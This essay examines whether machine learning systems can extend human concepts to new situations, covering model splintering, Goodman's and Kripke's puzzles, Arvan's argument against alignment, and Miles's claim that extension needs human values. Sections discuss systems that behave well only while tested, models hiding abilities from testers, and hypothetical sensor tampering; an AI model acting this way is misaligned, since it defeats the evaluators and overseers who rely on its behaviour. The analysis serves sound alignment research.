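# Can Machine Learning Systems Reliably Extend Human Concepts? The Arguments and the Evidence

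## What it means to extend a concept beyond its examples

Concept extrapolation means applying a concept learned in one range of situations to situations outside that range. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. A child who has met a dozen dogs recognises a dog of an unfamiliar breed, and a court decides whether an email counts as "writing" under a statute older than computers. The term comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly the work of Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Rebecca Gorman. Their work concerns machine learning systems, which learn concepts from a finite set of examples. Researchers disagree about whether such systems can extend those concepts as the people who supplied the examples would want, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they mean different things by "concept"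 and "reliably".

### Concepts and learned representations

A concept, here, is a way of sorting cases. Someone with the concept "wolf" can pick out the wolves in a pile of photographs. The Philosopher's *The Concept of Concept* distinguishes two senses of the word: a component of a mind, which a person uses in thinking, and a norm by which others can judge that thinking. For a machine, training produces the component and people supply the norm.

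To train an image classifier to recognise wolves, engineers run labelled photographs through a large network of adjustable numbers and nudge the numbers until the outputs match the labels. The trained network has a pattern of internal activity, called a learned representation, that differs between the wolves and everything else, and its output depends on that pattern. Training does not guarantee that the representation tracks wolves. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, describes a hypothetical classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. Telling white from green is simpler than telling wolves from foxes, and it would match the human concept on every training example, but it would label a wolf on grass as a fox.

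That wolf is *out of distribution*, meaning that it differs from the training data in a way that may affect the system's answers. Every new photograph differs from the old ones somehow, but a different background matters here because the background predicted the label in training.

People easily underestimate how many rules fit a set of examples. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes a data set of paired handwritten digits, in which a zero above a zero is labeled "zero" and a one above a one is labeled "one". People see two possible rules, one based on the top digit and one based on the bottom. A rule could also use only the upper left curve of either zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Each rule that fits all the examples so far is a *candidate extension* of the concept.

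### Model splintering

Franklin and colleagues argue that concepts that worked well can stop working because, outside mathematics, human concepts refer to bundles of correlated features, and those features can stop occurring together. Their main example is death. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain used to occur together, so people could define death by the heart, which was the easiest of the three to check. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, so an automated police officer using the old definition would wrongly arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

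Armstrong and Gorman call this *model splintering*, meaning that a concept breaks down when the picture of the world it relied on changes. *Concept extrapolation* repairs the concept by extending it to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When someone's goals or preferences depend on the concept, as they do with "death", this is called *value extrapolation*. Philosophers of technology use a related term, *conceptual disruption*, which *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* applies to any challenge to a concept's meaning that prompts a possible revision.

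"As much of its meaning as possible" doesn't specify which parts of the meaning to keep, so when features that used to occur together no longer do, somebody has to decide. For death, people mostly kept the loss of brain function as the criterion and dropped the stopping of the heart. A technology for rebuilding brains would force them to decide again.

Armstrong puts all such cases on one continuum. At one end is a car painted a new colour, which is still a car under the only sensible extension of the concept. At the other end are changes in basic physics, which can make it quite unclear what an old word should apply to. Armstrong's first attempt at a formal treatment covers the whole range. A model of the world consists of a list of features and a probability distribution over their values. One model might contain pressure, volume and temperature, related by the ideal gas law, while a later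 one contains atoms bouncing around. A translation links the two lists so that the probabilities can be carried across and compared. If they agree exactly, the new model has only added detail. More often they differ. For instance, once the model includes different types of atom, the ideal gas law turns out to be slightly wrong, and a distance between the two distributions measures by how much. Armstrong makes modest claims for this framework, since it is general enough to produce toy worlds where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails.

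### Mass and energy after relativity

Some concepts come through a change in physics with an obvious heir. In Newton's mechanics a body of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². Special relativity gives it a total energy of

E = γmc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and *c* is the speed of light. The two formulas look unrelated until one expands the second for speeds well below that of light:

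E = mc² + ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

The leading term is the same at every speed, so it cancels when one compares a slow body with a faster one of the same mass. The next term is Newton's, and the one after that is a correction, which for the Earth in its orbit is less than a hundred-millionth of the Newtonian term. Armstrong sees "a definite continuity" between the old concept of energy and the new one, and doubts there were many other ways to generalise the old one, though he allows that general relativity may be an exception.

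Mass is a slightly less clear case, because one can keep the word for *m*, the rest mass, which is the same for every observer, or use it for γ*m*, the "relativistic mass", which grows with speed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newtonians had not determinately meant either one and had "partially" referred to both. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, held the stronger view that the two theories use one word for different things, because Newtonian mass is conserved and Einstein's is convertible with energy. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that at low speeds both theories give the moon the same mass and use it in the same laws, to within scarcely measurable errors, and that there is no other close candidate for the word to name.

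Norton's reply works for the moon but is weaker against Field, whose two candidates for mass differ noticeably only at high speeds. Mass still has a clear successor in the sense that the choice between them matters little to a physicist. Anyone who knows a body's speed can multiply by γ to get one quantity from the other, and no prediction depends on which one is called mass.

### Temperature

Armstrong uses temperature as an example of a concept with two extensions. The quantity physicists measure and the felt warmth neuroscientists study both come from everyday judgments like "it feels hot today". Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, traces how they separated. Blocks of metal and wood left outside overnight in winter reach the same temperature but do not feel equally cold. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to a hand that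 has been in cold.

The first thermometers, in the early 1600s, did not reveal any of this, because people used them to compare similar things, such as two glasses of water or the breath of two patients. More ambitious comparisons showed that thermometers and the senses could disagree. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo found that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer. A report from 1710 describes someone blowing air at a thermometer with a bellows and seeing no change in the reading, although the same air would have felt cold on the skin.

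Physicists based their concept of temperature on the thermometer. They now define it as T = dE/dS at constant volume, which is the energy a system must take in per unit increase in its entropy. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the system's overall state. For a simple gas, temperature defined this way is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. The definition also gives a temperature to the radiation in a cavity that contains no molecules.

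Norsen would not call this a split, because on that view temperature was a new concept, formed when people learned from thermometers that felt warmth has several causes, and it has remained the same concept since. Armstrong's account begins earlier. Either way, an instruction from before the thermometer to "keep the room warm" can now mean keeping its temperature up or keeping it feeling warm, and a room with a marble floor can meet the first requirement but not the second.

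The physicist's branch then splits again. Chua (2023), in *T Falls Apart*, examines four procedures that agree about the temperature of a body at rest but give different answers for a body moving at close to the speed of light. The last column below gives the answers for a body whose temperature at rest is 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, moving at about 87% of the speed of light, where γ is about 2.

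| Procedure | Temperature of the moving body | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal heat engine, as Planck and the early Einstein analysed it | T₀/γ | 150 K |
| Ideal heat engine, as the later Einstein and Ott analysed it | γT₀ | 600 K |
| Thermometer travelling with the body | T₀ | 300 K |
| Kinetic theory of gases | any of the above, depending on a function the theory leaves free | 150, 300 or 600 K |
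| Thermal radiation | varies with the direction of view | no single value |

These definitions of temperature differ in more than name, unlike the two masses, which everyone can convert between. If moving bodies count as cooler, each of two bodies in relative motion is colder in the other's rest frame, so the direction of heat flow is indeterminate. If motion leaves temperature unchanged, the laws of thermodynamics lose their familiar form. Chua suggests either giving up the concept for moving bodies, much as physicists gave up absolute simultaneity, or replacing it with several. Einstein wrote to Max von Laue in 1953 that no view here was simply correct: "One can only try to undertake the transition as naturally as possible."

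*How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* (Rivat, 2025) proposes, as a general rule, looking for what a term in physics refers to only within the range of conditions where its theory is accurate. Galileo's "heaviness" shows why some limit is needed. The term could refer to a property of objects near the ground, a force between masses, the curvature of space-time or a swarm of gravitons, and nobody can tell which by watching things fall near the Earth's surface.

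### Three standards of reliability

People who argue over whether a machine can extend concepts "reliably" often have different standards in mind.

A *perfect* extension is right in every case. For "death", it would have to correctly classify even patients whose brains some future clinic could rebuild. This standard requires every case to have a right answer, which is doubtful where a concept is vague or people disagree about it.

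A *cautious* extension is never wrong when it gives an answer, but it may abstain instead of guessing. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay on whether a system could extend human concepts with a guarantee of safety, uses a one-sided version of this standard. It requires a classifier to be *conservative*, meaning that it never answers YES when the true answer is NO. Both standards also need a requirement that the system be of some use, because a system that always abstains is cautious and a classifier that always answers NO is conservative.

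An *adequate* extension is acceptable to people in nearly all the cases that matter. Armstrong aims for this kind of extension, describing it as "adequate, and survivable". It can include some mistakes, and someone has to say which people and which cases count.

A perfect extension is also cautious, but an extension can be adequate without being cautious, or cautious without being adequate. A system that makes ten confident mistakes in a million cases, none of them serious, may well be adequate, but it is neither perfect nor cautious. A system that abstains on half of those cases and gets the rest right is cautious, but it might be useless in a hospital. So a proof that perfection is impossible does not rule out adequacy or caution, and a good record on ordinary cases does not show that a system is cautious.

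### Why the question matters for AI

People state goals in words whose meaning is settled only for familiar situations. This is usually manageable among people because they can revise meanings as circumstances change, as when parliaments clarify statutes and dictionaries update their entries. An automated system may act on the old meaning before anyone has looked at the new case, and it can also create the new case itself. Franklin and colleagues describe a system whose goal is to lower carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. While the system can affect only the air, the readings track the amount of carbon dioxide. Once it can tamper with the sensors, it could lower the readings without lowering the carbon dioxide. In an AXRP interview, Armstrong makes the general point that an increase in capability involves a change in a system's model of the world, so goals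 defined in terms of the old model are liable to splinter just as the system becomes more powerful.

A system can have a concept without acting on it. Suppose that training rewards a system for videos of happy people. To predict the world well, the system may need a representation of actual human happiness, and Armstrong believes, without having proved it, that a system with a good world-model would find one fairly easily. But "make videos of happy people" fits the reward at least as well as "make people happy", so the system could use the human concept for prediction and still pursue the videos. A system can also act as if it had a concept that it lacks. The classifier that sorts by snow and grass behaves as if it had the concept of a wolf until the scenery changes. Good behaviour on familiar cases therefore does not show that a system has the concept, and even direct evidence that it does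 would not be enough to predict what it will do.

The debate has four main positions. Some sceptics argue that no finite evidence can fix a concept, because endlessly many extensions fit any set of examples. Others argue that people extend their concepts according to their values, so a machine without access to those values cannot extend the concepts to new cases as people would. Defenders of *natural abstractions* reject both views. They argue that many different learners would arrive at the same concepts, because the world is structured so that those concepts capture the information useful for prediction. Armstrong and others with the same aim argue that an extension only needs to be adequate, even where no single extension is the correct one.

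## The argument that no finite evidence can fix a concept

Armstrong's paired digits leave a learner with hundreds of rules to choose from, but one well-chosen extra picture, such as a zero above a one, would eliminate many of them. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke each described cases in which, however many examples a learner sees, some rival concept agrees with the intended one on all of them. The term for evidence fitting more than one hypothesis is *underdetermination*.

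### Grue and quus

In 1955 Goodman asked readers to pick a future date, *t*, and defined an object as *grue* if either

- someone observes it before *t* and it is green, or
- nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. If all emeralds are green, the first one found after *t* will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The grue hypothesis doesn't require any emerald to change colour, since the ones people have already seen stay green.

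The definition of "grue" mentions a date, which makes it look like a trick. Goodman replied by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are either observed before *t* and blue, or not observed before *t* and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and otherwise bleen", and would think that our word was the one that mentioned a date. Goodman held that what counts as a simple hypothesis depends on the language one starts with, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

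Goodman asked why people treat "all emeralds are green" as a legitimate conjecture, or *projectible*, when they would never take the grue version seriously. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses that he was not asking for a guarantee that the future will resemble the past. David Hume had argued in 1739 that there is no such guarantee, and Goodman agreed. Goodman's answer was that people have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none. That describes a human habit, and a machine with a different history might have different habits.

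Kripke's example, from a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, concerns arithmetic. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum this person has done fits both plus and quus. Now they work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic tells them that by "plus" they have always meant quus, so the right answer was 5. Kripke called the suggestion crazy, but asked what fact about the person makes it false. Pointing to a rule they learned, such as "count the two heaps together", doesn't help, because the sceptic can give the words of the rule a deviant reading too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the same argument to language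 models, which learn words from finitely many past uses.

The two puzzles differ in whether there is a fact to discover. Goodman takes it that the next emerald has a colour, and asks which prediction is justified before anyone sees it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke's sceptic denies that any fact makes "plus" mean addition, even after granting the person perfect memory and faultless arithmetic. Watching what the person does next wouldn't settle the question, because the sceptic can always call the answer 125 a mistake.

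Kripke thought the difficulty arose because a finite mind has to contain a rule for infinitely many cases. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, doubts this because a mind needs only a procedure it can keep applying, not all the answers at once. That seems right, since the school method of adding in columns is short and works for numbers of any length. But a procedure for quus is only slightly longer, so we can't tell which one a person meant from the fact that procedures are finite.

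A trained network raises both questions separately. What it will do next is a question of Goodman's kind, and it has a definite answer. Once training stops, the network's internal numbers determine its output for any given picture, even if nobody can work out that output without running it. Whether the output is *correct* depends on what people meant by their labels, which raises Kripke's question.

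### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, drew on both puzzles in a paper in the journal *AI & Society*. Arvan concluded that nobody can ever reliably align a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with human values, and summarized the argument for general readers in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. The argument in the two pieces runs as follows.

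1. A language model is too complicated for anyone to read off what it has learned. Arvan puts ChatGPT at about 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion adjustable numbers. Researchers therefore have to infer what function it has learned from its outputs and from activity inside the network.
2. Their observations cover a tiny fraction of the situations the model could meet. No model has ever had power over humanity, for example, so no test has recorded what one would do with it.
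3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit them too. One function might be "tell humans the truth". Another tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies.
4. So no evidence from before the change can show which function the model has learned.
5. Since the misaligned functions that fit always vastly outnumber the aligned ones, misalignment is always vastly more probable, however much evidence there is.

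The date in Arvan's example has passed without a takeover, but anyone can write the same function with a later date. "Infinitely many" is also imprecise. If each of 1.75 trillion numbers takes up 16 bits, the network has at most 2 to the power of 28 trillion possible settings, which is finite. The argument would still work, though, with an extremely large finite number.

The problem is that Arvan infers probabilities from numbers of functions. Functions that produce English until midnight tonight and random characters afterwards also vastly outnumber those that continue in English, because there are so many ways to produce random characters. Arvan's reasoning therefore implies that a chatbot will almost certainly produce gibberish tomorrow. The same reasoning would have wrongly predicted gibberish yesterday.

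### Counting hypotheses and weighing them

Probabilities have to add up to one, so infinitely many hypotheses can't all have the same positive probability. Some have to be less probable than others, and a long list of rival hypotheses may have very little probability in total.

Suppose a system has behaved well so far and might "flip" to bad behaviour on some future day. Before observing it, give probability ½ to the hypothesis that it never flips. Spread the other ½ over the possible dates, with probability ½ × 2⁻ᵏ for a flip on day *k*, so that day 1 gets ¼, day 2 gets ⅛ and so on. Each day without a flip eliminates exactly one hypothesis. After *n* such days the surviving flip hypotheses have a total weight of ½ × 2⁻ⁿ, and Bayes' rule gives

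P(never flips | *n* days without a flip) = ½ / (½ + ½ × 2⁻ⁿ) = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1).

After ten days this is 1024/1025, or about 99.9%. Infinitely many flip hypotheses still fit the evidence, but their total probability is 1/1025.

Arvan could object that giving "never flips" a starting probability of ½ assumes most of what needs to be shown. But any starting probability above zero would eventually become high if no flip occurred. If it started at one in a million, with the rest spread over the dates in the same proportions, 30 days without a flip would still raise it to about 99.9%.

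How the remaining probability is spread matters more. If the weights on later dates shrink slowly, in proportion to 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), then "never flips" starts at ½, reaches only 11/12 after ten days, and takes 1,023 days to reach 1024/1025. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, reaches a similar conclusion about a property that reverses after some very large number of observations. Its theorem favours the unreversed property only after enough observations, and until then the result depends mostly on the starting weights.

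So misalignment is not always more probable as a general matter of evidence, though it could be for a particular system if there were a particular reason to expect a flip. For example, xenon looked completely inert until 1962, and a chemist could have made up a grue-like word for gases that are inert until March 23 of that year and reactive from then on. On that day Neil Bartlett got xenon to react with platinum hexafluoride, so the prediction came true, but it did so because he had tried an unusually reactive compound, not because of the date. Likewise, a worry about an AI system becomes serious when someone can name a condition that would change its behaviour and that testing hasn't included.

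### What testing cannot rule out

The end of testing is the obvious candidate for such a condition. Suppose that before any tests, an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that a system is aligned, a 30% chance that it is openly misaligned, and a 10% chance that it behaves well only during testing. The system then passes a long series of tests that an openly misaligned system would certainly have failed. This rules out open misalignment but leaves the ratio between the other two probabilities unchanged. The probability that the system behaves well only during testing therefore rises from 10% to 10/70, or about 14%.

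The probability has risen to 14%, and a million more passes would leave it there, because both remaining hypotheses predict every pass with certainty. In general, if a hypothesis starts at 10% and predicts perfect behaviour throughout testing, no run of perfect behaviour can take it below 10%. By contrast, each day of good behaviour ruled out one of the flip dates.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this argument. Two hypotheses about a system are behaviourally equivalent, relative to a set of tests, if they give every possible test result the same probability. When a system can pick up any signal that correlates with being tested, even an indirect one such as the style of the questions, a finite set of tests establishes only that the system belongs to a class of equivalent systems, some of which may behave quite differently outside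 those tests. Santos-Grueiro adds that such tests can still expose particular failures and establish bounds on bad behaviour within the range they cover.

This helps with a common kind of dispute, such as the one in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional dialogue in which an optimist offers an example of GPT-4 accepting correction and a pessimist can't believe this is a serious argument. Both have a point. The example is good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't openly resist correction, but it is no evidence against the possibility that GPT-4 accepts correction only when it expects a test.

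Passing more of the same tests won't bring the probability below 10%. Researchers could try to design tests that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use, so that the two hypotheses again make different predictions. They could look inside the network for a mechanism that detects tests. Or they could study how training works and conclude that it rarely produces such systems, in which case the initial 10% was too high. Arvan replies that evidence from inside a network is also finite, and so is consistent with infinitely many later changes. That is true, but it repeats the counting argument and has the same weakness.

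Arvan also makes a better point, which doesn't depend on counting. Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and some have hidden their abilities from testers. That is a reason to give the hypothesis that a model behaves differently when tested a prior probability well above zero, whereas the hypothesis that its behavior will change on some arbitrary date deserves almost none.

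### No free lunch and inductive bias

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s, are a more respectable form of the counting argument. Suppose every input consists of three yes/no features. There are then eight possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them YES or NO. A learner sees the correct labels for five inputs, which leaves eight labellings that fit. For each unseen input, four of those eight give the label YES and four give NO. So if all 256 labellings were equally likely at the start, every method of guessing the remaining labels would be right half the time on average, even one that predicted the opposite of every pattern it had seen.

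The mathematics is sound, but the assumption that all labellings are equally likely is a strong one. If it were true, the examples a learner had seen would carry no information about those it hadn't, and people couldn't learn anything either. In a world with patterns, a learner can do well if it has a suitable *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit its data equally well. The theorems show that every successful learner needs such a bias, but not that machines lack one.

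Neural networks have a fairly strong bias towards simple functions. Chris Mingard and colleagues measured this bias in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using networks that learn to label strings of yes/no features. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, as Arvan's argument requires. But a network with random settings is much more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complicated one, and the researchers found that this bias cancels out the growth in numbers. When they altered the networks in a way that weakened the bias, the networks got worse at predicting labels they hadn't seen.

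This also partly weakens Goodman's point that simplicity depends on language. A philosopher comparing "green" and "grue" can choose either language, but a network's architecture, inputs and training procedure determine which functions it can easily learn. A network that receives no information about the date can't compute a function that changes on a date. Aaronson, drawing on complexity theory, asks how the size of a hypothesis grows as the learning problem gets bigger. Translating from "green" into "grue" and "bleen" adds a clause about *t* that stays the same length however large the problem becomes.

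### Why simple need not mean intended

A network's bias toward simple functions makes it unlikely to learn one that flips at an arbitrary date. This bias does much less to ensure that the network learns the concept people intended, because that concept may not be the simplest one that fits the data, as with the wolves and foxes.

Concepts that are simple for a network are also not always simple for a person. *Adversarial examples* are inputs, such as photographs with changes too slight for people to notice, that make a network give a very different answer. The philosopher Cameron Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects them to Goodman's riddle. Some researchers trace them to features of the data that the network detects but people find incomprehensible. If these features do predict the labels, a network that relies on them has made a reasonable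 inference from its data but has learned a concept that no person would have meant.

People sometimes understand the simple pattern but don't want it. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) warns that a preference for simple hypotheses can let in nonsensical or unfair ones. It gives the example of a hiring system that learns from twenty years of résumés at a workplace with a bias against women. "Prefer men" might be a short rule that fits the past decisions very well. The firm asked for good employees, but its records don't separate choosing good employees from preferring men.

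People do sometimes use concepts that, like grue, depend on a date. In many countries a novel is in copyright until 70 years after its author's death and enters the public domain on the following January 1, even though its text has not changed. A learner trying to infer what "in copyright" means from novels by recent authors would have no reason to expect this. The simplest concept that fits its examples is "novel", which is wrong because lawmakers deliberately made copyright expire.

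### Whether the argument proves too much

A child learns "dog" from a few dozen examples that also fit endlessly many other concepts. If finite evidence could never fix a concept, children could not learn words and people could not understand each other. They do both, so the argument must be wrong.

This reply seems decisive against anyone who uses Kripke's sceptic to argue that machines in particular can't have our concepts. The sceptic's argument was originally about people. If no fact makes "plus" mean addition when a person uses it, there is no human concept of addition for a machine to lack.

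The reply is weaker against an argument like Goodman's, because it shows only that *some* learners can get from a few examples to the intended concept. W. V. O. Quine's explanation was that people are born with similar standards of similarity, so a child who generalises from a few dogs will tend to generalise as the parents did. A network starts without those standards. A language model may pick up many of them from the enormous amount of human writing it trains on, but establishing this requires experiments, since the example of the child can't show it.

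Arvan accepts the comparison with people but concludes that AI systems will need to be kept in line as people are. People can't verify each other's values either, on this view, so they rely on police, armies and social pressure. But deterrence also depends on predicting behaviour, because it works only if a system that has responded to penalties so far keeps responding to them. The hypothesis that the system "responds to penalties until March 1" fits the record equally well. If Arvan may dismiss that hypothesis as far-fetched, engineers may also dismiss hypotheses with arbitrary flip dates.

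The methods people use with each other may also not carry over to machines. *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025) argues that people can do without inspecting each other's minds only when they have roughly equal power, ties to a wider society and a real responsiveness to criticism. The essay points to sociopaths and authoritarian governments as cases where these conditions fail. Disapproval and exclusion usually have some effect on people because no single person can overpower everyone else, but a sufficiently powerful AI system might not depend on anyone's approval. This is a reason to worry more about machines than about other people, though it concerns power and has little to do with how many hypotheses fit the evidence.

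### Shared practice, dispositions and natural properties

Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to stop looking for a fact inside the speaker. People may say that Jones means addition by "plus" as long as Jones's answers agree with everyone else's often enough and Jones's mistakes look like ordinary mistakes. Saying this is useful because it helps people choose, for instance, a grocer who will count apples as they would. A machine could meet this standard for arithmetic, and a calculator arguably does. The standard gives less guidance on new kinds of cases, because people haven't yet agreed on how to describe them. When surgeons first restarted a stopped heart, people had no established practice of calling such patients dead or alive, so there was no agreed answer for a machine or a person to match.

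Another reply is that what people mean is what they are *disposed* to say. Someone who means addition would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, even if nobody ever asks. Kripke objected that some numbers are too large for any human brain to add, so dispositions can't separate addition from a version of quus that differs from it only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn compared the case to a glass, which is fragile even in places it will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that a glass would still be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. This dispute matters little for machine learning, because people care about cases that a system could actually meet.

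The problem of error matters much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If what people mean by "+" is just whatever they are disposed to answer, this person means a function other than addition and has computed it correctly. Likewise, a network that is disposed to call a wolf on grass a fox would have made no mistake and would just have a different concept of "wolf". The dispositional theory may well be a good account of which concept a network has, but people need a standard from outside the network to say that it has the wrong one.

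David Lewis looked for that standard in the world. In a 1983 paper he argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that share them really are alike, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit their use. Green things resemble each other more than grue things do, and quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, because it lumps together two different procedures. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both colours and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people generally know what they mean without inferring it from facts about naturalness.

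Even if Lewis was right, his theory is about what words refer to and doesn't predict what a particular learner will pick up from examples. The word "wolf" could refer to wolves because they are the most natural group that fits the photographs, while a network trained on those photographs still sorted images by whether they showed snow. Defenders of natural abstractions do make a claim about learners, and experiments could test it, unlike Lewis's claim about reference.

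## The argument that extending a concept requires human values

David Lewis expected the world to determine which of several candidates a word refers to. Robert Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, argued that in strange enough situations people's values determine the referent instead, so a machine can't extend even plainly factual concepts without knowing something about those values.

### Miles's argument

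Miles was responding to Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), a research proposal from the Alignment Research Center. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond. The system may make plans too complicated for people to understand, so the researchers wanted a way to train it to answer factual questions truthfully, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" People would still answer questions like "Should we go ahead with this plan?" themselves. The system would therefore need human concepts but not human values, which are much harder to specify.

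Miles thinks that this division of labour fails for unusual plans.

1. When a situation is novel enough, people revise their concepts before they can apply them.
2. How they revise them depends on their values.
3. A data set of purely factual questions and answers contains no information about those values, because its designers left them out on purpose.
4. So a system that learns from such a data set can't work out how people would extend their concepts to novel situations, even if it has learned their present concepts perfectly.

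Under this conclusion, a machine could still extend human concepts if it had some other source of information about values. Miles credits conversations with Alex Flint, who later tried to prove a related claim.

An incident at a paragliding event illustrates premise 2. People there sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed for both legal and practical reasons, and whether a pilot had a licence was a matter of fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The newcomer belonged with the unlicensed pilots if the purpose of the distinction was to obey the law, but with the licensed ones if it was to keep beginners out of difficult conditions. Both ways of adjusting the concept fitted the facts, and examining more pilots' papers would not have helped anyone choose between them.

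Premise 2 is plausible for "licensed" but less so for some other concepts. Physicists extended the concept of energy to relativity without consulting anyone's values, and they had hardly any choice about the result. Even if they were serving an interest in accurate prediction, training a machine to predict already builds that interest in. The paragliding case requires slightly more. The people at the event could have stated the purpose of their distinction in a sentence, and a system given that sentence and the records could probably have placed the newcomer as they did. Judges use the same method when they ask what a statute was for before deciding whether an email counts as "writing". Miles's argument is strongest for concepts such as "healthy" or "alive", which serve so many purposes that nobody could list them all.

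Premise 3 is slightly too strong. Factual questions carry some information about the people who ask them, since somebody chose to ask about the diamond and not the dust on the pedestal. But this information is limited. If every licensed pilot in the records is experienced and every unlicensed one is a beginner, the records suggest that somebody cared about one of these differences but don't show which one.

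### The outsider and the thick concept

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about a version of Miles's claim that concerns openly evaluative words. Calling an act "cruel" normally condemns it, as calling it "bad" does, but also gives some idea of what the act was like. Bernard Williams named such concepts *thick* in 1985, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* recounts. In 1981, John McDowell thought that an outsider couldn't learn to use such a word without understanding the outlook behind it. He concluded that "cruel" can't be separated into a factual description and added disapproval. If it could, an outsider who felt no disapproval could learn the factual part and apply the word to new cases just as everyone else does.

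Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects the cases that make this argument attractive. Margaret Little pointed out that people can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt or forgetting a friend when sending out party invitations, whereas a spinal tap causes pain without being cruel. Simon Kirchin described a young child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, or it might be kind if the child's teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing might be kinder after all. Further facts could keep changing the verdict indefinitely, so a learner who knew only the factual features of past cases would have trouble judging a new one.

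Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith took similar reversals as evidence for the opposite view. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they imagined people who judge an action wrong because it broke a promise, then right when they hear that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again when they hear that many more lives were lost as a result. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that people learn moral words from finitely many examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be a miracle if the examples had no pattern in common.

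They also argued that a word must apply to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* defends McDowell's position against this argument, and I-don't-know-which-feature cases show why a defence is possible. Two acts that are alike in every factual respect can't differ in cruelty, but it doesn't follow that all cruel acts share a factual feature that other acts lack.

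The argument from finite learning also has a gap. Children who learn "cruel" know what it is like to be hurt or left out, and adults show some feeling when they correct them. Their success shows that there is a pattern learners like them can pick up, but a learner who doesn't already react to cruelty roughly as other people do may be unable to pick it up.

McDowell's claim about outsiders also looks too strong. An atheist scholar of religion can often predict what believers will call blasphemous while thinking nothing is wrong with blasphemy. The scholar does this by understanding what believers care about, and McDowell could accept that, since the outsider in his argument lacks even this understanding. Similarly, a machine learning system may need a good model of people's values to predict how they will use "cruel", but it doesn't have to share those values.

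Väyrynen questions whether values have anything to do with the difficulty. Nobody can say what all painful experiences have in common without using "painful" or a near-synonym, and "painful" isn't an evaluative word. Definitions of "horse" and "red" have similar problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* (2025), whether an experience counts as painful can depend on both its intensity and its duration, and context determines the weight of each. The same reasons that make most ordinary words hard to define might therefore explain why an outsider fails to follow how "cruel" is used. *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* similarly argues that the factual part of a thick word's meaning would not settle what the word applies to, whether or not evaluation is part of that meaning.

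This objection weakens McDowell's support for Miles, because a word can resist definition without depending on anyone's values. It is also somewhat encouraging for machine learning, because engineers train networks on examples instead of definitions, so a network might still learn a concept that nobody can define in other terms. The objection doesn't undermine the paragliding case, where people could describe both candidate extensions but still needed a purpose to choose between them.

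### Inferring what people want when their concepts differ

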